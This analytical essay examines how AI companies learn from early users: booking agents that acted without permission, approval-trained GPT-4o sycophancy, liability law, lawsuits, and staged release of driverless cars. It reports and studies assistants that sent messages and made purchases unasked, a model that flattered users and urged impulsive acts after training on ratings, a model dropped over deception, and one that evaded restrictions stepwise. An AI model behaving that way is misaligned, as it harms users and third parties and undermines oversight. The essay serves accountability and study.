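Many early users liked Instinct very much. Fintech Brainfood's *You know that thing we did?* describes asking it to book a family Sunday lunch at a local pub. Instinct found the pub and dealt with its awkward web form. When the writer asked a few days later to move "that thing" back 90 minutes, it correctly identified the booking. Neely (2026), in *Instinct invite*, called it the first of many assistants to become part of his daily life. It managed his inbox, made bookings and watched for things he would otherwise have had to check.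 Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found it extremely useful for email and flight tracking, but was uneasy about privacy.

These accounts are good evidence that the product is useful, which matters when weighing its failures, but weaker evidence that it is reliable. If an assistant takes ten actions a day for a month without a mistake, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on its failure rate. At that rate, a user who had been delighted for a month would still have an even chance of a serious mistake in the next 70 actions.

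The behavior that users praised also helps explain the complaints. Fintech Brainfood's writer was pleased that Instinct acted on a vague request without asking what it meant, but Stanton lost trust in it because it acted without asking. A company that trains on approval will hear from many people who liked not being asked, and from a few for whom the assistant guessed wrong. It could resolve much of this by having the assistant consider how hard a mistake would be to correct. The assistant might reasonably guess when moving a pub lunch, which is easy to correct, but it should ask before cancelling a flight, even if the question annoys most users.

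That September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, partly because the model was more likely to proceed without permission. Stanton's complaint describes a similar fault that reached an early user.

### Muse and dots

In September 2026 two much larger companies, Meta and OpenAI, released assistants that do similar work, called Muse and dots. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its users, and Constantin calls it the closest comparison to Instinct. It spread far beyond an invited group. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November people in the United States had downloaded it millions of times and Meta had launched it in the UK. Once a user gives permission, Muse can read their email and complete purchases and bookings without further effort from them.

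This kind of permission is broader than that in OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, which required users to confirm each purchase. A user who gives it once agrees to a category of actions without seeing the restaurant, the date or the cancellation fee. Meta may well add checks for individual purchases, but the permission alone wouldn't have prevented a mistake like the $200 table.

Meta did hold back one feature. Reuters found that the company was testing human contractors to place Muse's phone calls, an option it had switched on for half its employees, as Constantin reported. The limited test is cautious, but using contractors makes the agent's reliability harder to measure, because a contractor might notice that the assistant has asked for the wrong day and correct it. Meta would need to count those corrections as failures of the assistant, or the software would look more reliable than it is.

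Most of the problems reported with Muse so far involve the businesses it contacts. Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answered a call from a very realistic voice. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss told it never to call again. In the United States, Resy has banned booking bots after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) asks whether an ordinary person can still get a table at a popular restaurant.

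These bookings may all have been successes for the users. An assistant that refreshes a page all day and gets the table has done what its user wanted, and the user will probably rate it highly. The restaurant's staff and the diner who would otherwise have had the table are worse off. A company that learns only from its users' reactions would train its assistant to do this more often.

### When harmed users leave

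Stanton disconnected her email and Cohen deleted his account. Both publicly explained why, so Spear Street could still learn from them. Users who leave without explaining don't provide that evidence, and even those who explain are no longer there to test the repair. After Stanton disconnected her email, Instinct couldn't send another unauthorised message from her account, so the lack of new incidents there wouldn't show whether engineers had fixed the problem.

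This can make an unchanged assistant appear to improve. Suppose 10,000 people try one. A thousand of them connect everything and use it heavily, and 30 per cent of those suffer a wrong booking each month. The other 9,000 use it lightly, and 1 per cent of them do. Everyone who suffers a wrong booking leaves, and nobody new joins.

| Month | Heavy users at the start | Users with a wrong booking | Share of all remaining users |
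|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 490 | 235 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 168 | 136 | 1.6% |

The failure rate per user falls by 60 per cent in five months because the people most exposed to failures have left, although the assistant is as unreliable as before. Dividing failures by bookings instead would help, but only if heavy users' bookings are no riskier than other people's. If the company then opens the product to the public, new heavy users will arrive and the rate per user will go back up.

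In practice, some users will stay after a bad booking because the assistant saves them hours, but the error is still in the same direction as long as harmed users are more likely to leave than others. The error also affects training, because a model that learns from the sixth month's users learns mostly from people who give it easy tasks.

A company can reduce the problem by following everyone who joined in the first month, including those who stopped using the assistant. It can treat a disconnected email account as a possible failure and review the last few actions before the disconnection. It can also ask people why they left, though those who feel betrayed may not reply. The company's interest in learning conflicts with the user's right to leave. Yang wanted his Gmail records deleted, and Instinct's policy lets users delete collected Google data by closing their accounts. If a company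 deletes everything at once, it may lose the record of what went wrong. It could let departing users choose to leave behind the log of one failed task, with names and private details removed.

Businesses that block assistants distort the figures in the same way. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge on sites that block agents. If an airline stops an assistant from reaching its cancellation page, the assistant will cancel fewer flights by mistake. The figures would improve even though the assistant was no better at telling a question from an instruction.

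### Who pays for an unwanted booking?

*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls US legal protections "murky", and the $200 restaurant table shows why. The restaurant may have a valid booking even if its customer never wanted one. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for a person even if nobody reviewed the deal. The Act lets people out of some deals they themselves make by mistake with a company's software, if that software gave them no chance to correct the error. It doesn't clearly help someone whose own software made the mistake.

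Instinct's original terms allowed the assistant to enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user. Spear Street could use a term like this to argue that the user had agreed in advance to whatever the assistant arranged, though it doesn't settle every dispute with a restaurant.

The user might try to recover the money from a bank. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from unauthorised payments, to as little as $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days. However, under official guidance on the Act, customers who give someone a card to use are fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use it. A court might refuse to apply this rule to an assistant because it isn't a person, but a bank would have an obvious reason to argue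 that the rule applies.

US law caps a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no authority, real or apparent, and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority means the cardholder's behaviour gave others good reason to believe the user of the card had permission. Connecting a card to an assistant that makes bookings could create apparent authority. The cardholder can also dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the restaurant presumably did hold the table.

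The law has long allowed software to make binding contracts, so Direct Message News goes too far when it argues that no settled law covers these cases. Its claim is fair for the losses that follow when software exceeds its instructions. If the bank refunds the $200, it will usually try to recover the money from the restaurant, which held a table that went unused. The assistant's maker may pay nothing, whether or not the bank gives a refund.

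KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks have warned consumers to be careful with AI shopping assistants. This is sound advice while the law is unclear, but it also makes it easier for a bank to argue later that a customer knew the risk.

Some businesses have gone beyond warnings. On 11 November, United (2026) announced restrictions on unauthorised third-party assistants, citing unintended purchases, account changes and use of air miles. It also noted that a human has to confirm at check-in that bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the airline reserved the right to cancel bookings made in breach of the new rules, so a traveller could lose a correct booking because an assistant made it. The safety reasons may be sincere, but the ban also suits United commercially,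 since its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants no new intermediary between itself and its customers.

### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service. The directive also applies to free products that a company supplies as part of its business, so it can cover a free beta.

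The directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. Injury includes damage to mental health if it is medically recognised. Purely financial loss doesn't count. Applied to the kinds of failure described so far, the results are uneven:

- a wrong ticket or a $200 restaurant fee falls outside it
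- a deleted folder of family photographs falls inside it
- the loss of a company's booking database falls outside it
- a misdirected message that ends a friendship falls outside it, unless it causes a recognised illness

Victims of financial mistakes will therefore still depend on contract law, consumer law and their banks. The directive makes claims for covered losses easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Disclosure matters for agents because the company usually holds the only full record of what the software did.

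Under the rules, a manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise after release while it still controls the product, including those caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a needed safety update. It may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries can limit this defence. The test is what the field knew, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. For example, after Claude Code deleted a user's home folder in December 2025, any developer would struggle to argue that such a fault was undiscoverable. That gives companies a legal reason to study one another's failures, which they have often been slow to do.

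The directive's effect on Instinct is uncertain. Constantin reported in September that Spear Street hadn't said whether it operates in Europe.

### Liability and the reason to learn

A company's incentive to fix a fault depends on how much of the harm it pays for. Suppose an agent makes N bookings a year, a repair would lower its failure rate by d, and each failure costs L. If the company bears a share s of the losses, the repair pays for itself within a year when

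s × N × d × L > c

where c is the cost of the repair. Take the booking agent that buys a wrong ticket once in 1,000 bookings, and suppose it makes a million bookings a year. Halving its failure rate prevents 500 wrong tickets, worth $100,000 at $200 each. If the repair costs $60,000, it is clearly worth making. A company that bears the full loss will make it. One that bears a fifth of the loss saves only $20,000 and has no financial reason to bother.

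If each wrong ticket cost $50,000, the same repair would prevent $25 million in losses, and a company that bore only 1 per cent of those losses would still make the repair. So unclear liability hinders learning most where losses are small and common, and few people would go to court over such losses.

Even without a lawsuit, the company bears some of the harm through its reputation. וייזברג (2026), *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes Instinct as having grown without spending a dollar on marketing. A company whose product spreads by recommendation has good reason to fear a post like Stanton's. But investors seem to have been untroubled. Spear Street was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $2.5 billion in August, and by late September it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion.

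Liability can also discourage a company from recording near-misses, since its lawyers may advise it to keep fewer records that could help a claimant. The EU's disclosure rule reduces this incentive because missing evidence can count against the company. A company might also respond to liability by asking users to confirm every action, which shifts blame to them without making the assistant more accurate.

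Compensation also gives users a reason to report a mistake, such as a wrong ticket, and to explain what happened. If the booking agent's maker refunded every $200 mistake, it would pay $200,000 for a million bookings, or 20 cents a booking, and would get a much more complete count of the agent's failures. Some people would make false claims, but the company could compare each claim with its record of the user's instructions. If each mistake cost $50,000, refunds would come to $50 a booking, so a company would probably need to cap refunds or what the agent may spend.

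### What early users agreed to

There is a reasonable case that Instinct's early users accepted its risks. They sought invitations to an unfinished product and could choose what to connect to it, and many worked in technology. Neely reported that Instinct was free during early access, and users like him got something they valued. An adult who wants to risk $200 for fewer chores should arguably be allowed to.

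But that agreement means little unless the user knows roughly what the risk is. OpenAI's published error count for Operator gave its users at least a rough idea. Users can't tell from a warning that an assistant "may make mistakes" whether to expect one a week or one in a lifetime. Instinct's policy advises users not to rely on the assistant for actions that require financial judgement, but also gives the example of handing over payment details so that it can book rides. A careful reader could have trouble telling which purchases the company considers safe.

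Users who agree to one use of an account haven't agreed to every other use. Stanton let Instinct connect to her email but still expected it to check before sending. Vo let it read her messages but apparently hadn't agreed to let it keep them after she disconnected it. A company could ask for these permissions separately and keep sending and spending off at first. Users would find the assistant less impressive in the first week, but their consent would more clearly cover what it does.

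None of this applies to people who never signed up. The words of everyone who had written to Vo were copied into Instinct's archive, presumably without anyone asking them. A diner who loses a table to a bot gets no benefit from the bot's training. Captain Compliance predicts that employees will connect personal assistants to their work accounts whether or not company policy allows it, which would expose colleagues and clients too.

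Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear from the start that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This gives a little protection even to people who are not the company's customers. Strauss was in London, outside the EU, and had to ask whether the caller was an AI. Being told at once would have let him hang up sooner, but it would not have prevented the call.

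Third parties also have little influence on what the companies learn. Strauss could tell the bot never to call again, but a restaurant owner isn't a user and can't leave a rating. United plans to show customers where to get help when an agent takes an unintended action, but their reports will presumably go to the airline, which has no duty to pass them to the assistant's maker. Restaurants, airlines and banks hold much of the missing evidence, including how many of an assistant's bookings ended in a dispute, a cancellation or an empty table.

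## Chatbots that pleased users and harmed some of them

Users will dislike an assistant's wrong restaurant booking once they find it, but flattery is harder to catch because they may enjoy it and rate it highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. User feedback had helped cause the fault. ChatGPT mostly talked rather than acted, but an agent that learns from ratings could go wrong in the same way, and OpenAI's account of the episode is unusually detailed.

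### How ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

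An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell a product that nobody wants. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w, the total reward is

R = w × primary + (1 − w) × approval

The honest reply scores higher only if w is above two thirds. Suppose w starts at 0.9 and the update makes three changes that each lower w by 0.1. Any one change leaves w at 0.8, and the honest reply still scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. All three together leave w at 0.6, and the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Something like this may explain why each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

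In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read the reply, and the person quitting their job reads it months before their money runs out.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI's usual offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

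The company then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The test counted thumbs-ups, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Since OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, the test was likely to favour it, and adding more early users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported during the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

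The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick, but OpenAI recognised the fault only after releasing the new version to nearly all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

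OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This is the most important of its changes, because it lets testers' judgement override evidence that users like a model. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after its researchers raised concerns about deception, is consistent with that promise. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight.

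OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers would know they were testing something, unlike the April users, because OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. But people who volunteer to try a new ChatGPT probably like ChatGPT already, so an alpha group might fail to detect flattery for the same reason the A/B test did.

### Lawsuits over injuries and deaths

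The April update lasted less than a week, but the lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm that allegedly developed over much longer periods. The company can't undo that harm by restoring an old model.

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined twelve cases from across California into one proceeding. OpenAI supported this, but the plaintiffs in two cases opposed it. Five of the first eight cases were wrongful-death claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependency, citing its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability.

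By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency.

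OpenAI disputes that it is to blame. It told the court that Adam Raine, who died at 16, caused his own death by misusing ChatGPT (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It responded to the eight states by pointing to its protections for teenagers and adding that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

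The February order was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The same is true of a federal ruling in April 2026 on a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because the family had also sued in state court, and the judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In the California proceeding, the two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from stricter product liability rules. There is no such dispute under the EU's new directive, which counts software as a product.

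Two of the complaints directly concern learning from users. In one, according to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, alleges psychological harm over several months of 2025 and says OpenAI never responded to four notifications concerning suicide. If that is true, the process of learning from users failed after a user had done the hardest part, which was to notice the harm and report it.

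The other complaint comes from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and his father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried about it. The family alleges that Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and that it romanticised death in reply. By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and retrained its default model to handle such conversations better. If the allegations are accurate, the retraining failed in the kind of case it was meant for. Estimating how much it helped overall would require data from many conversations.

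### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI published counts of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), along with an update to GPT-5. The company wrote guides to good and bad responses with advice from more than 170 clinicians, used them to train the model, and then measured how often the model's responses fell short of them.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
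|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses on hard cases, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score before the update | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score after the update | 92% | 91% | 97% |

The suicide figure in the first row covers users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since many people would have had them anyway.

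The counts are also uncertain, because the signs are rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90 per cent of them, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, would flag about 1,630 per million, more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive evidence of improvement, because the raters had relevant training. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found fewer poor ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and they found smaller gains than OpenAI measured in real use. There, OpenAI reported 65 per cent fewer poor responses than from the August version of GPT-5. It had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer than GPT-4o in mental health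 emergencies. Together, the two falls would come to about 74 per cent, compared with the 39 per cent the clinicians found for psychosis and mania. The clinicians saw only difficult conversations, which may explain much of the gap.

The automated scores deserve less weight. OpenAI says in an addendum to GPT-5's system card that it built the tests around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well, so they may miss weak points that the update introduced. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to define a poor response, so every automated figure depends on the guides being right. None of the measures tracked whether users ended up better off.

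### Risk that builds up over time

A question about medicines may be harmless by itself but alarming from someone who talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI addressed this kind of gradually emerging danger in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), which describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

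In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses within one long conversation improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting points, and a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, would be a 50 per cent improvement but leave four responses in ten unsafe. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and an error about someone's state of mind could affect later conversations.

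This is a sensible response to what OpenAI had learned, but it covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A person who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot may never say anything that would justify a safety summary.

Independent evidence is limited. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, tested users' complaint that GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Its researchers knew of no earlier published study that had measured this.

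### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after many objected. OpenAI (2026) says some needed more time to move creative work to another model. Others were grieving, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, quotes a user who wrote "I cried all morning" and compared the old model to a friend.

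Not everyone who objected was dependent. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of personal attachment in 402 (27 per cent). Many other users complained that they had lost a tool they relied on for work, or that nobody had given them a choice. Being attached to a chatbot isn't an injury, and some of these people may have been better off with it.

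OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

The users most attached to the model were among those with the most reason to campaign for it, so a company that followed their feedback would have kept a model known for flattery. OpenAI did this in August, keeping the model for another six months. Removing it also caused relational harm, at least to people who experienced the change as losing a companion. OpenAI gave no notice in August but gave two weeks' notice in January, which let people save conversations or say goodbye. Longer notice, with support for those who were struggling,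 would probably have been kinder.

### Why this harm is hard to learn from

Every reply in a harmful conversation can look acceptable on its own, much as OpenAI's long-running model got past restrictions through individually harmless steps. A week-long A/B test will end before most of the damage appears. Ratings may not reveal the damage either, as Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users showed.

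The hardest part is showing that a chatbot caused the harm. Talking to a chatbot all evening may make a lonely person lonelier, or the loneliness may be why they talk to it for so long. A court can examine one person's messages and history, but will struggle to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT. A company could answer the narrower question of whether one version causes more distress than another by randomly assigning users to the two versions and comparing how many later show signs of distress.

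If a new version raised the share of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.077 per cent, a test would need about 2.35 million users on each version to detect the difference, by the formula for comparing two failure rates. At ChatGPT's size in October 2025, that increase would mean 56,000 more users with such signs every week. A small A/B test would almost certainly miss it, even if it measured distress instead of approval. A test large enough to detect it would involve waiting for signs of psychosis to accumulate in people who hadn't agreed to take part.

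### What only wide use could reveal

These numbers also support OpenAI's best defence. A preview with 1,000 users would include, on average, less than one person a week with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to learn how the model treats such people. OpenAI says that real use helps it find subtle problems, and that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Testers working from old assumptions might not have thought to look for this. Wide use also gave OpenAI realistic material for its tests of long conversations, and enough traffic to estimate how common the problems were.

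The defence is convincing about the scale of the problem and the change in how people used ChatGPT, but less so about the flattery itself. OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was off, and Williams and colleagues had shown in 2024 that training on approval could make a chatbot manipulative. The company could have run a few hundred old conversations about personal problems through the new model and asked clinicians to read the replies.

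Companies also learn from wide use only what they measure at the time. OpenAI published its estimates of distress among users six months after the April update, and it hasn't published comparable figures for the days when the update was live. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT that week, and there is still no public evidence of whether more of them than usual were in crisis.

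## Staged release of driverless cars and medicines

Like AI companies, makers of driverless cars and medicines learn from early users, but they have to report injuries to regulators who can stop them. By contrast, no outside body required OpenAI to count the people in crisis while its flattering update was live. Because driverless cars and medicines can kill, their makers have had to decide how much harm to risk at each stage, and they have left a better record of the results than AI companies have.

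### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

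Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the measurement. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, asks why anyone would use only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars each driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The larger fleet would still kill just as many people over that distance.

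Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation. Strigini agrees that accident-free miles alone are slow to prove safety. He also points out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. According to Automotive Fleet, they thought it might be impossible to establish a car's reliability with certainty before the public used it. AI companies argue for early release on similar grounds, whereas Kalra and Paddock called for new testing methods and regulation that evolves with the technology.

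Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Those miles don't complete the test, because Waymo changed its software, vehicles and cities along the way, and its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. But injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates after far fewer miles.

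### Waymo's record

Waymo opens each city in steps. At first, a trained specialist sits in the car while it drives itself. Then the specialist leaves, and the car carries only employees, then members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone who downloads the app. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from its waiting list between February and August 2026 before it opened the service to everyone. Waymo also reviews its system's safety against published criteria before putting it on public roads.

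The best independent evidence on the results comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. The researchers took 1,692 federal crash records from several companies, removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, and read the remaining 736. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. The comparison group was human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

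Waymo's own figures cover more miles. The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Period and distance | Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024, 50 million miles (IIHS) | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
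| 2021–2024, 50 million miles (IIHS) | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| To March 2026, 220.6 million miles (Waymo) | Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| To March 2026, 220.6 million miles (Waymo) | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| To March 2026, 220.6 million miles (Waymo) | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo put the reductions at 82 per cent for injury crashes and 95 per cent for serious ones. The March figure for serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 99 per cent, a large improvement even at the low end.

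The two sources disagree much more about human drivers than about Waymo. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while Waymo's benchmark is 7.25. Part of the gap arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy districts it serves. Waymo also raised its benchmark to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82. Even with Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent below the human rate, so the advantage seems real, though its size depends on the method.

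Some details are less certain. In a paper accepted by the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of any severity and found that Waymo cars collided with cyclists about as often as human drivers did, but they had only three cases. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

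### Did Waymo improve with experience?

Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the fall could be chance. The injury crash rate fell further, from 0.66 to 0.20, but there were only about 14 injury crashes in total, so this is borderline evidence of improvement.

Waymo provides a better clue where it explains the statistics on its safety page. Over 71.1 million miles, it reports 34 crashes in which an airbag opened. By 220.6 million miles, the total was about 66. If both counts use the same definition, the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles over the first 71.1 million miles to 0.21 after that, which is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo was also driving in a different mix of cities by then, so easier roads may explain some of the drop.

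Waymo's crash record relative to human drivers has barely changed. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and its June 2026 update gave the same figure after 220 million. Both figures are cumulative, so they respond slowly to recent changes. Studies of Waymo at different times found crash rates 64, 55 and 68 per cent below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding. These results don't show how much of that safety came from passengers' trips and how much from simulation, better sensors or test driving.

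### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla has taken almost the opposite approach. Since 2020 it has developed Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the car's owner watches and takes over when necessary. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported in early 2026 that owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD, about 30 times Waymo's driverless total, and were adding more than 20 million miles a day.

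Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for regulatory approval in Europe, reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. It also reports improvement from year to year on roads other than highways. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, traffic or time of day, and owners may prefer to switch FSD on when driving is easy. The figures also measure the software and an attentive human together, so a crash that the owner prevents by taking over doesn't count against FSD.

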